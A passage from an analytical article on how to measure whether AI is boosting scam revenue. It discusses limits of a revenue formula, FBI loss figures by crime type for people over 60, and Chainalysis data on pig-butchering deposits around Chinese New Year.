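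Finally, scammers can run out of victims. The formula counts every conversation as equally profitable, although scammers presumably try the most promising targets early and people learn from warnings. Ransomware income fell 8% in 2025 even though the number of victims rose 50%. Income per victim therefore fell by almost 40%, or by about a third if Chainalysis's total eventually reaches $900 million.

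The formula could also understate AI's effect. If AI is more persuasive than the worker it replaces, income could rise without any saving in labour, and the formula would not include that gain.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be the income of the same operation before and after it started using AI, compared with similar operations that didn't. Chainalysis may be well placed to make this comparison for scams, because blockchains record the date of every payment to an AI vendor and every deposit from a victim. The comparison that Burns Koven presented does not separate income before AI use from income after it. An AI developer that knew a scam's wallets could also check whether deposits fell after it banned the scam's accounts. The cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't include such a check.

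A weaker test is whether the crimes where AI should be most useful are growing fastest. The FBI reports yearly losses by crime type for people aged 60 and over, whose total losses rose 59% in 2025.

| Crime reported by people aged 60 and over | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | $20 million | $77 million | +281% |
| Card and cheque fraud | $34 million | $72 million | +113% |
| Investment | $1,834 million | $3,519 million | +92% |
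| Romance | $389 million | $584 million | +50% |
| Tech support | $982 million | $1,041 million | +6% |

The growth in phishing and investment scams is consistent with AI helping scammers. But romance scams, which depend heavily on written conversation, grew more slowly than the total, while card and cheque fraud, which needs little conversation, more than doubled. One year of complaints is also a short, noisy record, and many scammers were already using AI in 2024.

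Chainalysis reports that since about 2022, deposits to "pig butchering" scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, even after adjustment for trends and seasons. Burns Koven cites this as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important role in the scams. The drop also suggests that much of the income stops when staff take time off, although those staff could be launderers or managers rather than the people writing to victims. AI personas can work through the holiday, so the yearly dip should shrink if they take over the work that brings in the money.
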